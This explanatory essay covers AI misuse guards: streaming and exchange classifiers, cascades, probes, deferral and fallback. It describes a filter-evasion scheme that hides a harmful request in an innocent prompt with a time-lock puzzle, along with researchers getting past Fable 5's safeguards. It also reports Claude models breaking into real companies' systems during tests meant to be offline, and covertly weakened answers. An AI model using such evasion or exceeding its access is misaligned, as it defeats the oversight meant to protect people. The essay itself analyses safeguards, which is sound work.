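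An exchange classifier counters this by reading the reply together with the prompt. The reply makes the riddle understandable, and a scattered question often becomes recognizable once the model starts putting it together. Cunningham and colleagues didn't train a new classifier. They let their existing prompt classifier keep reading as the reply was generated, which roughly halved the rate of serious breaches per attempt. A probe already has the same benefit, because the activations at each token of the reply depend on the prompt.

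But a guard that is given the prompt along with the reply may judge the prompt alone. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in their own streaming guard, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. They wrote 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless reply, which a guard that read the replies badly would sometimes do. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

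This happens because only 2.2% of the roughly 145,000 harmful replies in the training data contained any harmless text before the harm, so a guard could score well in training without reading past the prompt. Anyone who trains on replies from a model that complies immediately will get similar data. A guard that judges only the prompt would also block the partial, safe answers that OpenAI now trains GPT-5 to give to risky questions. Cunningham and colleagues report no matched-pair test of this kind for their exchange classifiers.

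Lenin and colleagues tried matched examples that differ only in the feature that matters, the remedy OpenAI had used for "black women". They generated about 106,000 replies, pairing each harmless reply with a harmful one to the same prompt. Half of the harmful replies began harmlessly. Both replies in a pair had to come from the same language model. In an earlier attempt they came from different models, and the guard scored 88% on the pairs but barely improved on other tests, probably in part because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the reply.

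A guard retrained on the new data took the replies into account but became less accurate overall, so the team averaged its weights with those of the original guard. Across six public test sets, the averaged guard raised 912 false alarms instead of 1,465. In an earlier round, however, averaging lowered the share of harmful turns caught in mid-reply from 72.6% to 47.6%. The team chose the averaged guard, which had better overall scores, although a streaming guard is meant to catch harm in mid-reply.

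### When does a reply become harmful?

Anthropic's weighted loss needs only a label for the whole exchange, and the classifier learns during training where the harm is. The Qwen Team at Alibaba instead labels the token where a reply becomes harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards in three sizes that classify every token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find where a training reply becomes harmful, the team cuts it off after each token and has several language models continue it many times. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.

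This test alone would mark too many tokens as unsafe, because a model without good safeguards may continue a harmless opening with harmful text. A second model therefore classifies only the text so far as safe or unsafe. The first token that fails both tests marks the turning point, and every later token gets the reply's own label. Our two replies about synthesising a compound would then both have the label "safe" on their shared opening, which removes the contradiction before training starts. The method takes a lot of computation, because the models have to generate many continuations for each token of each reply.

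In use, the guard flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, a much shorter wait than Anthropic's 16-token average. Its F1 score is only about two points lower than that of the Qwen guard that reads finished texts. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful replies caught. Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 83.6 for their own guard on six English test sets, and 81.0 for the best streaming Qwen guard, which is five times its size. Their lead deserves some suspicion because they built their corrective data from mistakes that earlier versions had made on those same test sets, and also chose their thresholds there. Neither guard's score is comparable with Anthropic's results, which come from different attacks on a narrower subject.

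A guard's timing is harder to score than its final verdict. The Qwen Team found that people rarely agree on the exact token at which a text becomes unsafe, so they asked annotators for the first unsafe sentence and dropped cases where the annotators disagreed. On the 813 remaining replies, the guard's first flag fell in the chosen sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse when a reply included the model's reasoning, which is long and disorderly, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The digit reader's assumption that labels are fixed and agreed is already doubtful for whole replies, and it hardly holds for the point at which a reply becomes unsafe.

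Some researchers question whether a guard should wait until harmful text appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast the risk from the text so far. An opening that turns harmful half the time should therefore score 0.5. A forecasting guard can stop a dangerous reply before the dangerous part, but it will also stop some harmless replies that begin the same way. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs in Chow's rule. A company might reasonably use forecasts for replies about nerve agents but wait for harmful text in replies about household bleach.

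Alternatively, the guard can check text shortly before the reader sees it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the reply at the end of each sentence and displays only sentences that have passed, while the language model writes the next one. The Qwen Team tested a version that holds back 40 tokens, deletes any text the guard flags as unsafe, and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of harmful prompts, this raised a small Qwen model's share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The retries delayed the reply by an average of 70 tokens, or a second or two at the speed of most chatbots.

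## Can a cheap filter screen traffic for an expensive one?

A guard that can judge a subtle exchange takes a lot of computation, and nearly all the exchanges it would read are harmless. Face detection posed the same problem 25 years ago, because a program has to check every position and size at which a face could appear in a photograph. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that did this for 15 images a second on an ordinary desktop computer, by spending almost no computation on places that obviously contained no face. Their second paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, estimates that a typical image has about 50,000 places to check, of which at most a few dozen contain a face.

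### The arithmetic of a cascade

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a face detector that runs up to 38 classifiers in sequence on each region of an image. The first checks only whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks and whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose, which takes about 60 processor instructions. With a low enough threshold, it discards half of the regions without a face and keeps nearly every face. The remaining regions go to a second classifier, which uses ten features, and then to the later ones. The detector discards a region as soon as one classifier rejects it, and reports a face only if all 38 accept it. On average, fewer than two classifiers run per region.

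Let $d_i$ be the share of faces that stage $i$ keeps, out of those that reach it, and $f_i$ the same share for places without a face. After $K$ stages, the cascade has kept

$$D = \prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i \quad \text{of the faces and} \quad F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i \quad \text{of the rest}$$

Suppose there are ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of faces and 30% of everything else. Together they keep $D = 0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of faces and $F = 0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, of everything else. If one stage alone would produce about 15,000 false faces per image, all ten would produce about one for every three images.

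These formulas don't assume that the stages make unrelated errors, because each rate is measured only on the inputs that reach that stage. But the rates are hard to achieve. A stage that repeated the previous stage's checks would keep everything it received, so Viola and Jones trained each stage on the non-faces that earlier stages had wrongly kept. Later stages therefore had harder cases to learn from and needed more features.

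The cascade also needs early stages that almost never discard a face, because later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover discarded faces. If each of the ten stages kept 90% of faces instead of 99%, the cascade would find only 35%. Standard training counts missed faces and false alarms equally, so Viola and Jones lowered the thresholds after training. They then devised a training method that counts a missed face as several times worse than a false alarm. In a complete detector that found 91% of faces, this method halved the number of false alarms.

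If stage $i$ computes $n_i$ features and passes on a share $p_i$ of what it receives, the average number of features per place is

$$N = n_1 + n_2\,p_1 + n_3\,p_1 p_2 + \dots$$

If a cascade has ten stages of 20 features and each stage passes on 30% of what it receives, the average number of features computed per location, $N$, is about 29. A single 200-feature classifier computes all 200 each time. Viola and Jones compared a cascade and a single classifier of these sizes and found that they were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. The saving depends on faces being rare, because a location that contains a face has to go through every stage.

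### Cascades that save money

Researchers first revived cascades for language models to save money. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed sending each question to a cheap model, having a small scoring model estimate whether the answer was reliable, and paying for a more expensive model only if it seemed unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues mention a related method, HybridLLM, in which a small model routes each question to either a large or a small language model before either one answers.

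An early mistake does less harm in these systems than in a safety cascade. If FrugalGPT wrongly accepts the cheap model's answer, the user only gets a worse answer. If the first stage of a safety cascade wrongly passes an exchange, someone may get help with a nerve agent that the second stage would have blocked. FrugalGPT's first stage also has to answer questions well enough to satisfy people, whereas a safety cascade's first stage can be quite bad at separating harmful from harmless exchanges, provided that nearly all its mistakes are false alarms. Finally, some users would gain a great deal by getting past a safety filter's first stage, but nobody benefits from tricking FrugalGPT into giving them the weaker model.

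### Anthropic's two-stage guard

Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads replies together with their prompts, needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller language model in front of a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model needed about a third as much computation as the guard. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and at that setting it escalated about 10% of traffic to the guard.

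If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

This total is less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage contributes 0.333 to it, or 77%. Even if the second stage cost nothing, the total would fall by only 23%, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

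The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe as the filter. The probe takes almost no compute, so nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to the exchanges the probe escalates. In a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, it escalated 5.5% of exchanges. The average compute per exchange is then about 0.055 units instead of 0.433, which is consistent with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

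| System | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Staging accounts for only part of the savings. The two-stage guard cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but a newer and better optimised second-stage model would have cut the cost threefold on its own. The improvement in refusal rates also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first streaming guard, but their own rebuilt version of that guard had a rate of 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The production system's main achievement is its low cost.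 The first guard added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and at 3.5% of that, the production system would add less than 1%.

### Why early false alarms cost so little

Out of a million exchanges, the production guard's probe escalates about 55,000 to the second stage, which clears about 99% of them and refuses about 500. If the probe made the final decision at the same threshold, Claude would refuse one exchange in 18, too many for customers to accept. The probe works well as a first stage because a false alarm only adds a computation that the user doesn't notice.

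Chow's reasoning shows roughly how low the first threshold can go. In the earlier worked example, where a miss carried a penalty of 1,000, a guard with no reviewer should block at a probability of harm just under 1%. Suppose a second-stage check carries a penalty of 0.01 and is always right. Escalating then has a lower expected penalty than allowing whenever $1000p > 0.01$, or $p > 0.00001$. The threshold for escalating is therefore about a thousand times lower than the threshold for blocking. A real second stage makes mistakes, which raises the escalation threshold somewhat, and a limited computing budget may require a higher one still.

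OpenAI also tolerates first-stage false alarms, which only trigger a further check, but its biology monitor filters by topic. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier determines only whether a text is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more computation, examines the texts that are. Anthropic's first stage is instead meant to recognise jailbreak attempts. A topic filter has the easier job because it doesn't have to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology, and OpenAI can change its rules by changing only the second stage. But the filter escalates every harmless biology question, such as a student's question about proteins. The extra computation is manageable when biology is a small part of the traffic, and much less so for a company whose customers are mostly biotech laboratories. Disguised requests can get past either design. If an attacker makes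 a request look like something other than biology, OpenAI's second classifier never examines it.

### What the first stage drops

A cascade produces no record of the harmful exchanges that its first stage misses, because no later stage examines them. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it investigated cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first investigation examined about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude was thought to have been online and found three incidents. The search for relevant transcripts had missed some, and staff noticed this only because they were assembling files for an outside evaluator. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, which a more careful review of the original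 141,000 could not have found.

For its second attempt, the company used a cascade with a much wider first stage. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Developers could estimate a live guard's misses by sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the second stage, but the sample would have to be very large. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful and the first stage misses one in ten of those, the second stage would have to check about a million unflagged exchanges to encounter a single miss, and it might not flag that one. Anthropic instead set its first threshold using recorded attacks, so the threshold is only known to be low enough for similar attacks.

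### Do the two stages make the same mistakes?

The sixth assumption was that the stages of a cascade rarely miss the same inputs. This is the wrong requirement for a strict cascade, which blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10% of harmful exchanges, 19% get through when the misses are unrelated, but only 10% when both stages miss the same ones. A strict cascade needs a first stage with very few misses, and it needs the two stages' false alarms to be unrelated so that the second stage clears what the first wrongly flagged. The assumption is the right requirement for two guards that can each block an exchange alone, because a harmful exchange then has to get past both.

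Anthropic's production guard is not quite a strict cascade, because the probe's score still counts after escalation. With $z$ for the logits, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the second-stage classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.3, or a 79% probability of harm. Strong evidence from the probe can therefore outweigh a mistaken "harmless" from the language model. If the probe gives a score of 1 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −1.25, or 22%, which corrects a mild false alarm from the probe. When the two make unrelated errors, combining their scores can thus reduce both missed harm and false alarms among exchanges that reach the second stage.

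There is some evidence that a probe and a language model make less closely related errors than two language models do. On a collection of recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked the exchanges. The Haiku-based guard's rankings agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based guard also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two language models brought only a modest gain. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the language models read the text while the probe reads Claude's activations. Garris and Wilson's advice to give their digit checker information of its own seems to apply here too.

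This evidence is limited because two classifiers can rank attacks differently and still both miss the most dangerous one. The researchers also chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, but equal weights did almost as well, so this can't have inflated the result much. A bigger uncertainty is whether the classifiers' errors stay unrelated when an attacker targets both at once.

### A limit from cryptography

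In all these systems, the filter uses much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, no such filter can work on prompts, however well its developers train it.

The theorem applies to any program that writes harmless prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough. For each such program, there is an adversarial program that runs about as fast, and a language model from which the adversarial prompts can obtain harmful output. No filter significantly faster than that model can tell the two programs' prompts apart. The filter can't reject everything, because it has to let the harmless prompts through.

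The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many processors. The standard example is to start with a number $r$, square it $t$ times, and keep only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two primes:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, a solver has to square ten times in a row modulo $n$, getting 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and so on, and ends at 16. The setter knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, which is 4, and compute $2^4 = 16$. With enormous primes and an enormous $t$, this shortcut is still quick, while the setter can make the repeated squaring take as long as they like.

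An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request in an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, with the solution to the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes text makes random choices between words. The attacker has it take these choices from the bits, so that in a question about gardening a 0 might produce "roses" and a 1 "tulips". The finished prompt is as natural as any other.
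3. The language model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the disguised prompt from a real question about gardening.

The third step is the weakest, because ordinary chatbots don't search their users' gardening questions for time-lock puzzles. The theorem proves only that prompt filters fail for at least one model, which Ball and colleagues build for the purpose, so filters may still work for Claude or GPT-5. They admit that the construction is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

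Real attacks, such as scattering a question across a computer program, do use a milder form of the same imbalance. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such disguises, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, which would make the imbalance more useful to attackers.

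Checking the output can help, because a model that decrypts a request for a bomb recipe must still write the recipe. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a weapon have to be usable by the person who asked, so a filter that reads the exchange has a reasonable chance of catching them, unless the user and the model share a code. However, Ball and colleagues' second theorem describes a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter takes longer to run than the model. In that construction, the harm itself is hidden behind a puzzle. The theorem is more worrying for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

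Probes avoid the theorems in another way, because both theorems concern filters with no access to the model's internals. By the time the model acts on a decrypted request, it has done the slow computation, and its activations should contain some trace of the request. A probe can read those activations without repeating the computation, so it still needs little compute of its own. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a linear probe finding the trace, though one might still miss it. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence. They note that a filter as capable as the model would also avoid the first theorem, but that its developers would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

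### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic has since used the protected model to assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The results of Claude's computation on the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens, whereas a separate guard would have to read the conversation from the start. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

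On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures treat the stronger classifier's flags as the standard, so they don't include any misuse it missed.

Larger models catch more violations. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* would predict these results, since it argues that spotting misuse is itself a capability and that developers should use more powerful models for it. The results also count against relying on small filters, at least for kinds of misuse that nobody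 has foreseen.

A false positive rate of 1% is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production guard refuses, so using self-assessment to block people would be very annoying. It also worked poorly in a test as a live block, reducing the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers seeing which wording gets blocked and trying another. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments silently, after the reply has gone out. Every night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with many serious ones to the company's safety staff. One customer had made more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Grouping also makes single errors matter less, since a harmless user will rarely collect dozens of urgent flags in a day.

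O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades Claude to cooperate may also get a favourable assessment, because the same weights produce both. Claude's refusal training and its self-assessment could then miss the same inputs. A small external guard understands less, but the user hasn't spent a long conversation persuading it. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had not identified, so it can't miss exactly the same inputs as the other guards. That doesn't show how often self-assessment and Claude's refusal training fail together, which is O'Shei's concern. Self-assessment also wouldn't help with the model in Ball and colleagues' proof, which has enough computing power to recognise the hidden request but is malicious by design and would presumably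 report that the conversation was harmless.

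## Who handles a request after the system rejects it?

At NIST, a digit that the network rejected went to a typist who could see it in context. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, $c$, to every handover, which makes sense if the typist is equally reliable on every digit. But people are often more reliable on some cases than on others. A radiologist may struggle with the same blurred scans that a machine classifies poorly, and a system that hands over the cases it is least likely to get right will then hand over the wrong ones.

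### Learning when someone else will do better

In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed "learning to defer", which trains a system on both the correct answers and the decisions of the person who would take over. The system hands over an input when the person is likely to do better. The ordinary reject option is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same on every input.

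A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A machine and a radiologist each read 200 scans:

| Scans | Machine right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred scans | 70 | 60 |
| 100 sharp scans of a rare disease | 90 | 98 |

Suppose the machine's confidence matches its accuracy and it rejects any scan on which its confidence is below 80%. It then gives the radiologist the blurred scans and keeps the sharp ones. The result is 60 + 90 = 150 correct readings, fewer than the machine alone (160) or the radiologist alone (158) would get. A system that has learned to defer keeps the blurred scans and gives the radiologist the sharp ones, for 70 + 98 = 168 correct readings.

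Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained one network to do both jobs. It has an output for each label and one more for deferring, like the spare channel on Chow's character reader. If $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $p_\perp$ the probability it gives to deferring, the loss on one training example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\ln p_\perp$$

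The second term counts only when the expert got that example right, so the network learns to defer on inputs where the expert usually succeeds. If the expert is right with probability $e$ on some kind of input, and a label is correct with probability $\eta$, the loss is lowest when that label gets $\eta/(1+e)$ and deferring gets $e/(1+e)$. So deferring has the highest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label. For the blurred scans, the most probable label gets $0.7/1.6 = 0.44$ and deferring gets 0.38, so the network labels the scan itself. For the sharp scans, the label gets 0.45 and deferring gets 0.49, so the scan goes to the radiologist.

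When an early chatbot replied "I can't help with that", nobody else picked up the request, and Anthropic's first streaming guard just ended the reply. A company with millions of users could hardly employ enough people to answer every flagged question within seconds. The fifth assumption, that someone competent takes over, therefore failed completely, and users had to deal with false alarms on their own.

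### Why hand a request to a weaker model?

Deferral returned in February 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced that some requests to the new coding model might go automatically to an older one, GPT-5.2, if the company's systems detected an elevated cybersecurity risk. Learning to defer sends a task to someone better at it, whereas this fallback sends it to a model that is worse at the dangerous part but still good enough for legitimate users.

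The penalties from the earlier worked example show why this can pay. Answering a harmful request cost 1,000 and blocking a harmless one cost 10. Suppose that a weaker model's answer to a harmful request does a tenth of the damage, and that an honest user who gets the weaker model loses 1. With $p$ the probability of harm, the expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } 1000p \qquad \text{block: } 10(1-p) \qquad \text{fall back: } 100p + (1-p)$$

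Sending a request to the weaker model has the lowest expected loss when $p$, the probability that the request is harmful, is between about 0.1% and 8.3%. For example, when $p$ is 2%, the expected loss is 9.8 for blocking the request, 20 for allowing it and about 3 for sending it to the weaker model.

The advantage of falling back depends entirely on the two new numbers. If the weaker model can do as much harm as the stronger one, falling back has an expected loss of $1000p + (1-p)$, which is always more than allowing. If the weaker model is no use to an honest user, the expected loss is $100p + 10(1-p)$, which is always more than blocking.

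OpenAI's first fallback, GPT-5.2, may not have met the first condition. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string, OpenAI's launch figures were 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also reports outside tests in which the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than the new model, with 100% against 86% on simulated network attacks and 80% against 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI still had a reason to worry about the new model, because it was the first to pass all three of the company's thresholds for cyber capability, including one for consistency. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was that dangerous. Any extra danger would have been in the model's ability to carry out long operations reliably, and falling back to GPT-5.2 would do little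 to prevent a single exploit.

OpenAI's cyber monitor has the same two stages as its biology monitor, and the second is a reasoning model that sorts content by risk. On a deliberately difficult test set of past failures and borderline cases, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the coding model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. Error rates on ordinary traffic would differ, but honest users did notice being flagged. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected complaints from developers, one of whom triggered a flag while tidying up a user interface and another while entering a machine-learning competition. Vaughan reports that after repeated flags, every request from an account could go to the weaker model.

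### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used fallback on a larger scale. On June 9, 2026, it released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mostly to defend important software. Claude Fable 5 had the same weights and went to everyone. Classifiers sent Fable 5's flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 if they involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation, which is the large-scale copying of a model's answers to train a competitor.

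In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal, and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, which leaves up to one session in twenty that did. The guard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused one exchange in 2,000. Although a session contains many exchanges, Anthropic would hardly have interrupted people so often if every interruption had been a refusal.

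How much protection did the switch provide? Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models compares Mythos 5, without safeguards, with Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a working exploit for a known flaw in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Finds an unknown flaw and gains at least the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
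| Reproduces a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is nearly true of the first row but false of the last. Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of the danger when the task is to turn a flaw into a working attack, but almost none when the task is to reproduce a flaw that someone has already described. Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to provide the protection for requests to reproduce a described flaw.

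The switch can also come late. In the Chrome tests, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, when Fable 5 had already done some of the work. Anthropic's apps switched to the fallback automatically and notified the user, but developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had their requests blocked unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

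The system card described a fourth restricted area, the development of frontier language models. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The card's original text, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that users would get no notice and that there would be no fallback for these requests. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, the model's internal activations or a small set of added weights.

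Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average looks tiny, but it means something different to the people affected. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, then about 30% of the requests from those organisations would get a deliberately weakened reply. (The real share is probably lower, because companies that train models tend to be heavy users.)

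The policy drew angry criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's research.

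Anthropic gave in the day after the launch, and requests about frontier model development began to fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 like the others. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives.

Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He wrote in Interconnects that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, whereas a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned" (quoted in Understanding AI). Visible fallback answers his complaint but not Howard's, because Anthropic's own researchers still have the stronger model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, sides with Anthropic on this point. It calls the hidden version a serious mistake but considers it legitimate for Anthropic not to want its best model building rivals' frontier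 models, even if the motive is partly commercial.

One reason not to tell users that the classifier has flagged a request is that attackers can use the notice to test the system. They can change a few words, try again and keep whatever gets through. If the system instead gives a slightly worse answer without saying why, the recipient can't easily tell whether the safeguard worked or the model just answered poorly.

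But honest users can't tell either, and they lose more. A researcher who gets a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another company's model. Without one, the researcher may spend a week on bad advice, or publish a benchmark score that reflects the safeguard and not the model. Anyone who works near the restricted area also has to wonder about every answer, even when the classifier hasn't flagged the request. Anthropic needs reports of false alarms to improve the classifier, and users can't report the ones they never see.

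A system can hide detection without changing the answer. Anthropic's self-assessment system runs unseen after each reply and leaves the reply unchanged. Attackers don't learn whether they were detected, and users aren't misled about the quality of the help they get, but the system can't stop a dangerous answer from going out.

### An export order and a wider margin

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

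Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

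By Anthropic's own account, then, the new classifier sends a request that weaker models can satisfy to one of those models. Under the cost formula, falling back gains nothing in this case. The retraining made more sense as a way to reassure a government that had just taken the product off the market. It may also have made sense as a precaution, since a trick that unlocks something harmless today may be a first step toward unlocking something worse. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will handle the next one.

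Anthropic attributed the extra false alarms to what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In spam-filter terms, the company lowered the threshold a long way and accepted the false positives.

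Fallback makes a wide margin affordable. Suppose that lowering the threshold brings in another 2,004 requests, of which 4 are harmful, and use the same penalties as before:

| Treatment of the 2,004 requests | Cost from the 4 harmful ones | Cost from the 2,000 harmless ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Block | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Fall back | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

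A company that can send rejected requests to a fallback, instead of only blocking them, should lower its classifier's threshold for rejection. This probably explains why Fable 5's safeguards were both unusually broad and commercially tolerable.

The margin also helps catch harmful requests that have been disguised. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones that had reached only into the margin, where requests are unlikely to do harm. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and its judgement concerned the incident that had led the government to intervene.

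Users encounter this margin when the classifiers flag harmless work. In its published list of cyber categories, Anthropic classes debugging, secure coding and log analysis as benign, but acknowledges that some of this work will still trigger the classifiers. It also blocks "a large fraction" of requests in a category it calls low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, though it doesn't consider these requests highly concerning. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic weeks earlier, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy".

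### From June's blunt filter to the end of the year

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold again or by building a classifier that separates the two groups better. Anthropic says it took the second approach in its August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, asked a range of experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now handles most everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

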